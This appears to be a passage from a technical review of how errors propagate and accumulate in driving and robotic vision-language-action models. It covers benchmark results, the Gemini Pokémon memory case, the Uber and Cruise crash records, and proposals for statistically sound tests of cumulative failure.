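|---|---|
| Perception | 0.664 |
| Memory across views and time | 0.596 |
| Reasoning about the future | 0.418 |

With 15 models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.52 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so the last figure is weak evidence of any relationship. The sample is also too small to establish that perception matters more than reasoning. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, which could produce such correlations even if no single skill helped with driving.

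All 15 models drove badly. The best, Gemma-3-it with 27 billion parameters, scored 12.6 on what appears to be a 100-point scale, and nine scored below 1.3. When scores are this low, a model can rank above another just because it happened to drive slightly further before failing.

A training experiment gives better evidence that open-loop skills carry over to closed-loop driving. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL 8B on its weakest open-loop tasks raised its closed-loop score from 0.9 to 8.0, although the training included no closed-loop driving. Fine-tuning on smaller sets of perception, memory or reasoning tasks raised it to 4.9, 5.2 and 4.6. These three gains are similar, so they might come from something the sets share, such as practice with road scenes. The experiment did not test fine-tuning on unrelated material for comparison.

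Many driving VLMs can't control a car directly because they output text. *BENCH2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) added a second language model, the translator, to turn that text into steering, throttle and brake commands. Four driving VLMs then completed between 2.7% and 13.0% of 220 routes. Dolphins, one of the four, completed 10.0% with one translator and 2.7% with another, even though both translators chose from a fixed list of commands. With the better translator, all four VLMs completed between 10.0% and 13.0%. Repeated runs varied by only about half a percentage point, so random variation doesn't explain the difference between translators.

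A failed route in this set-up could therefore begin with a wrong decision by the VLM or a wrong translation of a right one.

### Simple turns

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked why models that score close to human drivers on NAVSIM fail at ordinary right-angle turns. They collected 269 turns from three simulators, AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, which reconstruct real streets from driving recordings and render the view from wherever the model takes the car. They tested six released models, two of which, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, are VLAs.

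On NAVSIM's recorded turns, the four models with a comparable score produced a successful plan in 86–95% of cases. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the same four passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and simulator. These are the pass rates for all six:

| Model | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (VLA) | 18.6% | 12.9% | 41.9% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (VLA) | 66.0% | 28.2% | 41.9% |
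| UniAD | 4.3% | 9.2% | 57.1% |
| DrivoR | 13.2% | 37.8% | 54.3% |
| WA-JEPA | 8.9% | 33.3% | 68.1% |
| garage | 54.2% | 40.6% | 51.3% |
| Replay of the human drive | 100% | 89.4% | 88.0% |

The recorded turns are easy partly because about half begin with the car already turning, so the model only has to continue the movement. Removing the route instructions from garage barely changed its NAVSIM score but lowered its score on the closed-loop turns by 7 to 29 points.

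The Odyssey column counts some mistakes more than once. If a car leaves its route at one junction, it never reaches the later ones, and the benchmark scores each turn it doesn't reach as a failure. AutoVLA reached only about 60% of its scored turns. It passed 21.3% of the turns it reached, but 12.9% of all scored turns. The 12.9% figure is a fair measure of how much of the journey went well, but it understates how often the model passes a turn it attempts.

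To find the error that makes a turn fail, Gao and colleagues then ran each turn on HUGSIM from eight starts that differed slightly in position, heading and speed. The same model often passed from some starts and failed from others, although it had corrected most of the initial differences before the junction. The failed runs diverged from the successful ones inside the junction, where the car's heading drifted.

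Gao and colleagues tested whether a heading error causes failures by rotating the car 4° at the junction entry, on turns that the model normally passed. Without the rotation, the simulator reproduced the original run exactly, which is the same check that makes restored states usable in robot experiments. With the rotation, the garage model failed 3 of 17 turns, their own model 5 of 27, and WA-JEPA 14 of 44. The first two models failed when the rotation pointed the car towards the inside of the turn, and WA-JEPA failed when it pointed the car outwards. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused only one failure in 176 runs.

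They also did the reverse by rotating every plan in failed turns to cancel the car's current heading error. These small corrections, with a median of 0.7° on AlpaSim and 1.8° on Odyssey, rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, whereas rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued 3. This is strong evidence of propagation through the world, because changing only the heading changed what happened later. But the models in this test were not VLAs, and about half of the turns still failed.

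The models also planned worse from positions they had reached themselves. On AlpaSim, garage's plans strayed more than 1 m from the human's path on 2–3% of frames inside junctions when it started from recorded positions, and on 12% when it drove on its own. Some of that increase may come from how Gao and colleagues measured it, since a car already off the path needs a smaller new error to go beyond 1 m.

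There is little sign that AutoVLA's errors propagate through the text it generates. It plans from scratch at every call, and in about 60,000 calls it wrote no real reasoning, only a standard remark that the scene was straightforward. Alpamayo 1.5 writes a sentence before every plan, but when that sentence gave the wrong direction, the plan still mostly followed the navigation instructions.

### Recovering from a push

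Gao and colleagues also trained a model to make turns, starting from an open-source lane-keeping system. After training on human driving logs, it passed 51% of the AlpaSim turns. They then let it drive in simulation and, as in DAgger, labelled the states it reached with a path back to the human driver's route. After training that included these examples, it passed 76%. Leaving them out lowered its pass rate by 9 to 15 points on the three simulators.

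Next they pushed the car off its path at junctions and trained the model to return. The model recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a control model trained for the same time without the new data. On turns with no push, it did no better than the control on any simulator, and on HUGSIM it did about 17 points worse.

A high recovery rate after planted errors therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will recover from its own. Gao and colleagues found that the new model relied too much on the route it received. It had learned to return to that route, but in Odyssey, a different simulator, the routes often run metres outside the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the model had driven cleanly before this training, it still drove 2 cleanly with the usual route and 11 with an accurate one.

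### A pedestrian behind a parked vehicle

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that open-loop training can make closed-loop driving worse. In reconstructed street scenes, they made a virtual pedestrian step out from behind a parked vehicle in front of the car. A rule-based expert demonstrated how to slow down in advance and then stop. Over several rounds, the researchers generated more training examples of situations where each model still failed.

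In the open-loop test, the model receives images from fixed points along the expert's drive, and the score is the share of plans that don't hit the pedestrian. In closed loop, the model drives the car and replans every half second. A run counts as safe passage if the car gets past the pedestrian's path without a collision or another event that ends the run.

| Model and training | Open loop: plans without a collision | Closed loop: pedestrian hit | Closed loop: safe passage |
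|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, original | 26.1% | 35.6% | 59.5% |
| AutoVLA, after open-loop training | 57.9% | 74.9% | 22.7% |
| AutoVLA, after closed-loop training | – | 12.3% | 78.5% |
| ReCogDrive, original | 39.0% | 43.6% | 15.3% |
| ReCogDrive, after open-loop training | 76.5% | 9.8% | 42.9% |
| ReCogDrive, after closed-loop training | 53.4% | 4.9% | 85.9% |

Open-loop training more than doubled both AutoVLA's open-loop score and the rate at which the car hit pedestrians. The same kind of training improved both results for ReCogDrive, another VLA. Further training in closed loop made ReCogDrive much better at getting past the pedestrian but lowered its open-loop score, so which version is best depends on the test.

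Luo and colleagues don't isolate the reason for AutoVLA's decline. It may be that the expert has already slowed to 4 m/s in many of the open-loop images, whereas in closed loop AutoVLA has to slow the car itself. Gao and colleagues similarly found that DrivoR obeyed turn commands mainly at low speed. Human drivers have usually slowed down before a turn, so the problem didn't show up on recorded frames. The researchers reran 110 turns that DrivoR had missed at seven junctions, with the speed reported to it set to 2 m/s, and it turned in 63 of them.

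The researchers also tested ReCogDrive on a full-size van in an empty car park, pulling a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked vehicle. For the open-loop test, the expert drove the van and the models later made plans from its camera recordings. For the closed-loop test, each version controlled the van's speed in five trials, and a trial counted as safe if the safety driver didn't have to brake.

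| Version of ReCogDrive | Recordings: plans without a collision | Van: safe trials |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 1 of 5 |
| After open-loop training | 98.9% | 4 of 5 |
| After closed-loop training | 64.5% | 2 of 5 |

The open-loop version ranked first in both tests, although the version with closed-loop training had won easily in simulation. Five trials are too few to establish this ranking. If the original and open-loop versions were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur about one time in five. Luo and colleagues suggest that closed-loop training improved only the first half second of each plan, because the simulator executed only that part before moving to a new plan.

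A car that barely moves can score well on either test. The original version of LAW, a non-VLA planner, avoided the pedestrian in 96.7% of its open-loop plans. In closed loop it never hit a pedestrian, but it also never got past the pedestrian's path. Luo and colleagues therefore also ran every scene without the pedestrian, to see whether the car would drive on when nothing was in its way.

### The case for recorded logs

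Open-loop tests give nearly the same result every time and are much faster than closed-loop tests, which can take hours per model in CARLA. A developer can use open-loop tests to check thousands of rare scenes after each change to a model.

Open-loop scores may also predict closed-loop results better within one family of models. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo, which found that as one architecture gets more data and computing power, its open-loop loss and closed-loop failure rate follow a power law. This relationship doesn't hold across architectures. A developer who only enlarges a model might therefore use open-loop loss to predict a drop in failures. The power law doesn't cover other changes, such as training on one kind of scene. AutoVLA kept the same architecture through open-loop training of this kind, yet its open-loop and closed-loop scores moved in opposite directions.

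### What closed-loop simulators leave out

Even in a closed-loop simulator, other road users may not respond to a car's mistakes. For *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built 800 scenarios in CARLA from traffic that roadside cameras had recorded at 15 real junctions. The car under test can go anywhere, but every other vehicle follows its recorded path. They argue that simulating reactions for so many vehicles would make large tests impractical, and that current models of reactive traffic can behave erratically at busy junctions.

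Vehicles in replayed traffic follow their recorded paths and don't react to the test car. If the test car cuts in, the driver behind doesn't brake, so the simulator can't reproduce the chain of reactions that might follow. Replay can also introduce collisions. If the test car stops unexpectedly, the vehicle behind may drive into it, which Gao and colleagues report often happens to cautious models on AlpaSim. Real crashes, such as those of an Uber test car in Tempe and a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, involve people who can react at any moment.

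Scripted traffic can also obscure the skill being tested. HUGSIM inserts vehicles into most of its scenarios and steers some of them at the test car. The recorded human drive, which can't react to them, scores 0.88 in scenarios without these vehicles and 0.15 with them. WA-JEPA and garage have the same overall HUGSIM score, 0.46, although WA-JEPA passes 68% of the turns and garage 51%.

Models do best in simulators their developers have already used. Gao and colleagues compared models on three simulators. Five of the models had developers who had trained or reported results on one of the three, and these models passed an average of 64% of turns on that simulator and 36% on the other two. Results also depend on the simulator's controller, which turns each plan into movements of the wheels. When Gao and colleagues gave Odyssey a controller like AlpaSim's, one version of their own model passed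 half as many turns as before, though its weights were the same.

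## Physical robots and deployed systems

On physical robots, researchers mostly let the model make its own mistakes and record what follows. These tests include slipping grippers, loose joints and camera delays, which simulators often leave out. But without saved states, researchers cannot compare matched runs to link a later failure to an earlier one.

### Recovery on a low-cost arm

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four policies on the SO-101, a cheap open-source tabletop arm with imprecise motors and some play in its joints. Three of them, π0.5, Wall-X and SmolVLA, are vision-language-action models (VLAs). The fourth, ACT, is an older imitation-learning method without vision-language training.

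Each policy learned from 100 human-guided demonstrations per task and then attempted each task 20 times. The tasks were moving a pen from left to right, sorting a pink block from other objects, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder.

Yu and Qiu define a recovery opportunity as a failure event during a run, such as losing hold of an object. The robot recovers if it gets back to a valid state and continues the task without human help.

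| Policy | Runs completed | Opportunities | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 45 of 80 | 26 | 8 | 30.77% |
| Wall-X | 41 of 80 | 39 | 8 | 20.51% |
| ACT | 27 of 80 | 31 | 2 | 6.45% |
| SmolVLA | 26 of 80 | 31 | 1 | 3.23% |

The two decimal places suggest far more precision than these counts allow. One more recovery would have doubled SmolVLA's rate. A 95% interval runs from about 17% to 50% for π0.5 and from about 1% to 16% for SmolVLA, so π0.5 probably recovers more often than SmolVLA. The data don't show a clear difference between π0.5 and Wall-X. These intervals assume that the failure events were independent, but several may have come from the same run.

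The denominators also seem too small. A failed run should contain at least one failure event, yet ACT failed 53 runs and has only 31 opportunities. In the sorting task, it failed all 20 runs, 19 of them with an unstable grasp, but Yu and Qiu count just 7 opportunities. They must have left some failures out, and they give no rule for which ones.

The choice matters for the ranking. If every failed run counts as at least one opportunity and every recovery happened in a successful run, the recovery rate is at most 8 in 43 (19%) for π0.5 and 8 in 47 (17%) for Wall-X, and the gap between them almost disappears.

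Of the 19 recoveries, 11 came from packing snacks, where a robot can often pick up a packet it has dropped. π0.5 completed 11 of its 20 packing runs and recovered six times. If each of those recoveries saved a different run, it would have completed only five without them. SmolVLA had 16 opportunities to recover in the same task but never did, and it completed two runs. Recovery could therefore explain much of the difference between the two models in packing. But a clumsier policy may also leave the packets in positions that are harder to recover from. Wu and colleagues could control for this in simulation by restarting runs from saved states, whereas each policy on the SO-101 had to recover from situations its own errors had created.

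### Loops and mismatches

Yu and Qiu also sorted the failures by type. In a repetition loop, the arm repeats a movement or swings back and forth without getting anywhere. In a state mismatch, it carries on as if an earlier step had worked, for example by carrying an empty gripper to the box. These are the shares of failed runs with each label:

| Policy | Failed runs | Unstable grasp | Repetition loop | State mismatch |
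|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 35 | 91% | 91% | 46% |
| Wall-X | 39 | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| ACT | 53 | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| SmolVLA | 54 | 93% | 94% | 70% |

A fourth type, imprecise placement, appeared in at most 15% of any policy's failures. Yu and Qiu write that each failed run has one label for its main cause, but the shares add up to far more than 100%, so most failed runs must have had several labels.

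State mismatch is the closest of these to error propagation, because the arm misses a grasp and then moves to the box anyway. But the label is based on how the arm moved, and several causes can produce the same movement. A policy that is still executing an action chunk will briefly carry an empty gripper even if nothing in its context or memory indicates a successful grasp.

Repetition loops are just as ambiguous. If an arm misses a packet five times, its first attempt may have nudged the packet into an awkward position, which would be propagation through the physical world. Or the arm may misjudge the packet's position afresh each time because of a persistent fault, such as a greasy lens. The labels don't record the order of events, so they can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

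### Sound predictions and unstable runs

Hochedel and Lalonde (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to get OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT working on a UR5e industrial arm. They moved from recorded data to live operation in stages, which helps show where failures occurred.

Hochedel and Lalonde began with recordings of a similar arm that had been part of OpenVLA's training data. At each step, the model received the recorded image and predicted the next movement. The predicted path had roughly the right shape, but in the example they analysed, its movements were about 30–40% too short. They attribute this to the way OpenVLA rounds each movement to one of 256 levels. That explanation is doubtful, because rounding should make some movements too long and others too short.

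Movements that are too short don't necessarily make a run fail. An arm that keeps checking where the object is would still reach it, but in more steps. As with the car that drifted 4 cm a second, the outcome depends on whether the model corrects its position.

Without further training, OpenVLA moved the live arm steadily in one direction and then more or less stopped. It did this both in a close copy of the original set-up and in a new scene, and the arm's path hardly changed when the researchers moved the objects. This is probably not error propagation, because a model that barely responds to the camera will go wrong from the start.

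Next they trained OpenVLA on their own demonstrations, and its accuracy on the training data quickly reached 100%. Training went much the same way when they replaced the camera images with black ones. The model had evidently learned to reproduce the demonstrated movements without using the camera, which was impossible to tell from the accuracy figure alone.

OpenVLA-OFT came closer to the pattern the imitation theory describes. Its predictions were smooth and sensible one step at a time, but when its own actions determined the next step, its path moved further and further from the demonstrated one. Hochedel and Lalonde don't specify whether these closed-loop runs used the physical arm or a computation that fed each predicted movement into the next step, so the runs are weaker evidence about the physical robot than the live OpenVLA trials.

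A much simpler imitation network, trained on the same data, also drifted in closed loop but stayed fairly close to the demonstrated path. So the data can't fully explain the VLA's larger drift. They probably contributed, though, because most of the demonstrations came from scripts that moved the arm smoothly between waypoints, with few examples of recovering from a mistake.

In some datasets, the researchers randomly shifted the waypoints to add variety. The shifted points became the arm's intended targets, and the dataset recorded movements to them as correct. These shifts therefore gave the model no examples of getting back on course, unlike the noise that Zhang and colleagues added to the expert's commands.

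Hochedel and Lalonde attribute the remaining problems to small, systematic biases in the wider system, such as mismatched coordinate frames or images that are out of sync with the arm's position. The model outputs each movement as a change from the current position, so a constant bias accumulates, as the car's steering error did.

The study reports no success rates or run counts for these results. It documents a gap between prediction and execution on one robot, with two models that were already at least a year old, but does not measure the size of the gap.

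### What a case record can show

Researchers can trace an error further with logs from a deployed system than with a success rate, sometimes from one fraction of a second to the next. A good record can establish that a chain of errors occurred but not how often such chains occur, because people write these records after something has gone wrong, and nobody counts the times the same mistake did no harm.

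### A false goal in a Pokémon game

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on its Gemini models, describes a long run of the video game Pokémon Blue in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was the player and false statements entered its notes and stayed there. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had built the system that connected the model to the game. The model received a screenshot overlaid with data from the game's memory and responded with button presses.

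The system's memory resembled that of the streaming models. The system kept recent actions in the context and replaced them with a summary every 100 turns. Every 1,000 turns, it compressed the summaries again. The model also kept a list of goals, from its main objective down to contingency plans.

At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini repeatedly searched for the Tea, spending many hours on it.

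The mistake came from what the model had learned in training, so some of the repetition may not be propagation. The model could have recalled the wrong version of the game again each time it reached the guard. In a second run, the prompt told the model to play as a newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game, and it avoided several mistakes of this kind. That supports recall as the explanation for how the errors began, but not for how long they lasted, because a goal that the model never writes down can't persist.

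The report's description of "context poisoning" is better evidence for persistence. False statements about the state of the game got into several places at once, including the goals and the summary, and could take a very long time to undo. The model then pursued impossible or irrelevant goals. One plan was to enter and leave a house to try to get a guard to move. One would expect such persistence from the experiments with planted memory errors, since clearing one copy of a false claim leaves the others in place.

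In Zhang's system, a second instance of Gemini checked the same context for hallucinations every 25 turns. But according to the report, this reviewer was itself one source of the fixations. A reviewer that relies on the same summary as the player has little to check the summary against. The map was safer because a program recorded each explored tile directly, so a mistaken sentence from the model could not corrupt it.

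Long stretches of failure in the run could also have other causes. On one road, the player got stuck on a tile that required faster button presses than the system allowed. The model tried different ways to escape for four hours before it used a move that flies the player to another town. Someone who knew only how long it had failed might have blamed a false belief.

The report also describes "panic" when the player's team was low on health. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly mentioned the need to heal or escape, and it sometimes stopped using its path-finding tool. This may be self-conditioning, with each anxious sentence making the next more likely. But the team's health was still low, so the same situation may have kept prompting the same text.

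The Gemini 2.5 run shows that a false note can survive for a long time in a working system, even one with a built-in reviewer. However, Google does not say how many false goals Gemini adopted or how long they typically lasted, and nobody reran the game from the same point with a false goal deleted. Gemini 2.5 is also no longer a current model.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Records of two road crashes show how errors propagated through systems that had to act within seconds. Both cars predate the use of language models for driving, so the crashes are evidence about how a driving system handles its history, not about VLMs.

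On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software did. It detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its label for her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
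| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

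Each time the software changed the woman's label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was moving sideways. It treated unknown objects as stationary. Once it had classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for more than a moment, it predicted that she would travel along her lane like other traffic.

At 2.6 seconds, the software changed its label to "bicycle", which was closer to the truth than "vehicle". But under this rule, it also discarded the evidence of her movement, just as it had with the earlier changes.

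The lost history mattered because it caused a delay. Under Uber's limits on automatic braking, a stop from 45 mph takes a little over 40 m. The software also suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency, which adds 20 m. An emergency stop would therefore have had to begin about three seconds before the impact, when the label was still alternating.

The crash also had other causes. If the permitted braking couldn't prevent a collision, the software didn't brake hard to reduce its severity. The car's safety operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators. The log shows that the label changes disrupted the path prediction, but not how often they did so on other trips, when the object was a parked car or the operator was watching the road.

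After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's tracking history when the label changes.

### The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also struck her. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi stopped, wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her 20 feet.

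Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the collision. The harmful chain of events began when the robotaxi misjudged the impact. Pulling over can make sense after a minor side impact because it clears the road, but here the pedestrian was under the car, and pulling over injured them again.

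A recall notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, supports the link between the error and the manoeuvre. It warns that the collision detection system in Cruise's driving software could wrongly make the car move to the side of the road after a crash. The recall covers the 950 units with the faulty software, so that figure doesn't show how often the fault caused harm.

Carrier Management (2024) reports that after the woman fell, much of her body, apart from her legs, was out of the lidar detector's view. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view until the car's final stop, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track her.

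Uber's software discarded a correct record of the woman's movement, while Cruise's acted on an incorrect record of the collision. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes, but that change alone would not have stopped the Cruise car from acting on the wrong type of impact. However, the Cruise car had also tracked the pedestrian correctly until it hit her. Her last known position was evidence against a side impact and a reason not to move the car until it had located her.

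## How to build a test that detects cumulative failure

Suppose two systems each watch a kitchen for 1,000 frames, both with an expected accuracy of 90%. System A's errors are independent, whereas an error in system B lasts 50 frames on average.

If an error does harm only when it lasts at least 20 frames in a row, the two systems are very different. In terms of the two-state chain, B has a 2% chance of returning to the right answer after each wrong frame, so the share of its errors that last long enough is

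$$0.98^{19} \approx 0.68$$

For A, the share is $0.1^{19}$, which is zero for practical purposes. The table treats consecutive wrong frames as one error.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Average length of an error | 1.1 frames | 50 frames |
| Errors per 1,000 frames | About 90 | About 2 |
| Errors lasting 20 frames or more | Almost none | 68% |
| Chance of no error in 1,000 frames | Almost none | 10% |

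About one test in ten would give B a perfect score.

Some real systems respond only when a detection persists across several frames. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) describes a system that issues a warning only after it has detected a collision risk in a minimum number of consecutive frames.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) tested how error length affects an older driving system without a language model. In a simulator, a two-state chain hid the vehicle ahead for stretches of varying length. Detecting the vehicle in more frames reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if each gap was short.

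Frequent short errors were more dangerous when a pedestrian crossed the road. In that test, the software detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated them as a new object. When this happened in nearly half the frames, the software couldn't estimate their speed and didn't brake. Before running a test, the tester therefore has to decide which pattern of errors would be harmful in the intended use.

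An error can also cause harm after it ends. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), hiding the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds led to a collision in 27.3% of simulated motorway runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected and braked late.

### Counting runs instead of frames

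B's 1,000 frames also contain much less information than their number suggests. Stan's *Posterior Analysis*, a chapter in the manual of a statistics program, gives the formula for the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\rho_t}$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the correlation between errors $t$ frames apart. For B it is $0.978^t$, which makes the denominator 89, so the 1,000 frames give as much information about the error rate as about 11 independent ones. The standard error of the measured rate is about 9 percentage points, but treating the frames as independent would give 0.95. Matching the precision of 1,000 independent frames would take 89,000 frames, or about 25 hours at one frame per second.

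Scoring more frames from the same recording barely increases the effective sample size. If the tester kept only every tenth frame, it would still be about 11, and the money saved on labelling would be better spent on more recordings.

The true correlations are usually unknown, so it is safer to treat the whole run, meaning one complete video or rollout, as the unit of analysis. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, similarly recommends clustered standard errors for reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. These allow for correlation between answers within a group. The clustered standard error was 1.34 points on DROP, three times the ordinary one, but only 10% larger than the ordinary one on RACE-H. Miller also advises reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions. *TRACE* (2026), a study of long-video understanding, resamples whole videos to check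 its confidence intervals.

The test also needs enough runs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that ordinary confidence intervals fail on small evaluations and recommends a Bayesian model that includes the grouping.

In an experiment by Serval, none of 20 runs had a counter error when a reminder preceded every record. Resampling those runs gave an interval of 0% to 0% for the failure rate, because no resample could contain a failure. An exact calculation puts the upper limit of that rate at 17%.

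### Four histories, one set of new frames

The following protocol is a new combination of published designs, not an established standard. It starts with the model running on many streams, with its own answers left in its history. The right answers should change during each stream. At steps fixed in advance, such as 30, 100 and 300, the tester makes four copies of the run, each with a different history:

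| Copy | History at the branch | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Own | The model's real frames and answers | Serval's long runs |
| Repaired | The same frames, with every wrong answer replaced by the right one | Sinha and colleagues' corrected histories |
| None | Grey frames and neutral text | Yang and colleagues' inserted texture, Serval's neutral text |
| Planted | The repaired history with one false answer | Serval's altered counter, Xiao and colleagues' false reply |

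All four histories contain the same number of tokens, and all four copies then receive identical new frames. Suppose the copies are wrong on 18%, 10%, 15% and 16% of the following steps, in the order of the table. The model's own past errors then raise its error rate by 8 percentage points (18 minus 10), and the planted error raises it by 6. An accurate history lowers the error rate by 5 points compared with no history. A test that only removed the history, like FOLIO's, would show just a 3-point improvement.

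The tester has to apply the edits to everything the model carries forward. If the system summarises its past, the repaired copy needs a summary rebuilt from the repaired answers. The tester also has to recompute the KV cache from the first changed word onwards, or traces of the error will remain in the repaired copy.

Replacement answers should differ from the originals as little as possible, like the matched replies of Xiao and colleagues, because a change in style could affect the model independently of accuracy.

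Neutral text may not be harmless either. Serval tried four kinds of added text, including a restatement of the rules and a list of codes that the model had already seen. All four caused errors in a counter that otherwise made none. Using two different fillers would show how much the result depends on the choice of filler.

Running one copy twice, unchanged, measures how much the results vary by chance. Serval repeated three runs four times each and found that the repeats differed by at most one error. Results vary more in other set-ups. When Yang and colleagues gave a text-only model identical input for both videos of a pair, it sometimes gave two different answers, and when it did, both answers were right about as often as guesses would be.

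Because all four copies share the same new frames, the tester can compare them within each run. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because they remove much of the variation in difficulty. Detecting a moderate effect still takes a fair number of runs. If a planted error turned 20% of runs from success to failure, and chance turned 5% from failure to success, the tester would need about 85 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

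### Crossing memory with the scene

A robot's errors can persist in the physical scene as well as in its memory, so its test needs to vary both. The tester can adapt the four-version design of Xiao and colleagues by pairing a right or wrong memory with a scene that is either on course or displaced. The original design varied what the user saw instead of the scene.

In the kitchen example, the pot is empty in all four versions. The note describes it as empty or full, and the pot stands either beside the sink or on the hot hob. These invented figures show how often the robot would fail to finish the task:

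| Note | Pot beside the sink | Pot on the hob |
|---|---|---|
| "The pot is empty." | 10% | 30% |
| "The pot is full." | 25% | 70% |

The false note alone adds 15 points and the displaced pot alone adds 20. Together they add 60, which is 25 more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra amount is the interaction:

$$I = F_{\text{both}} - F_{\text{note}} - F_{\text{scene}} + F_{\text{neither}}$$

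Each $F$ is the failure rate with the errors named in its subscript. A positive $I$ means the two routes reinforce each other, and a negative $I$ means their effects overlap.

Whether the note's claim is true must not depend on the scene. If the accurate note also recorded the pot as beside the sink, moving the pot would make the note wrong, and the test could not separate the two routes. All four versions must also have the same number of steps remaining.

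The displaced scene should come from the robot's own mistake, with the simulator state saved and the run resumed from there. Comparing it with a second scene, displaced by random errors of the same size, would show whether the robot's own mistakes lead to unusually bad positions. Wu and colleagues found such a difference for errors caused by adversarial patches.

### What to report

No single score covers the whole course of an error, from its start to the end of the task. The tester should fix the length of the follow-up in advance and report at least five measures:

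| Measure | What to count | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of first error, by step | Runs that make their first error at this step | Runs that reach this step with no earlier error |
| Correction within $d$ steps | Errors followed by a right answer or workable state within $d$ steps | Errors that begin at least $d$ steps before the planned end |
| Recurrence | Corrected errors that return during the follow-up | Corrected errors with a full follow-up |
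| Later errors caused | Other errors in the planted copy minus those in the repaired copy | Planted errors |
| Final success | Runs that complete the task | All runs started |

The second measure needs several values of $d$, such as 1, 5, 20 and 100 steps. If the robot breaks something and the run stops early, the error counts as uncorrected. For errors in the scene, a true sentence in the notes isn't enough to count as a correction.

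The relapse rate can depend heavily on which runs are counted. In Serval's single-reminder test, it was 27% across all 15 runs, the denominator he had planned to use, but 50% across the 8 runs that had recovered. If all 15 runs were counted, a model that never recovered would have a relapse rate of zero.

A model can also change right answers to wrong ones, so the test should report both the correction rate and the rate of new errors. *Rethinking Video Agents* (2026) compares models' direct answers about a video with their answers after several rounds of looking at it. On one benchmark, the extra rounds led Qwen 3.7 Flash to correct 250 wrong answers and overturn 250 right ones, so its accuracy stayed the same. On another, it corrected 33.4% of its wrong answers and overturned 20.6% of its right ones.

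A test that stopped at a system's first correct answer would miss cases where the system later replaced that answer. *Supervising the Visible State* (2026) examined two sets of 127 and 270 queries in which a streaming system had a correct answer available but didn't use it in the end. In 66.9% of the first set and 71.9% of the second, the system had kept the correct answer for a time and then replaced it with one based on a later view.

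Repetitions of the planted error should not count as later errors, so each increase in a running count again needs its own score. The measure also includes indirect effects. If each error directly caused half of another error on average, the planted error would eventually lead to one later error in total ($0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots$).

A test should measure final success separately from the accuracy of the steps, because a model can get one right and the other wrong. In *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026), a video model sometimes listed every event with its time and then gave the wrong total. Wrong steps can also lead to a correct result, as when OneStreamer's two counting errors cancelled out.

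### Hard frames and short recordings

A model's errors cluster on frames that are hard to read. Suppose half the videos are hard, with a 30% error rate, and half are easy, with a 2% error rate, and errors within each video are independent. The model would then be wrong on 28% of the frames that follow an error and 14% of those that follow a right answer. The rate doubles even though no error caused another. Comparing the four copies on the same frames controls for this difference in difficulty.

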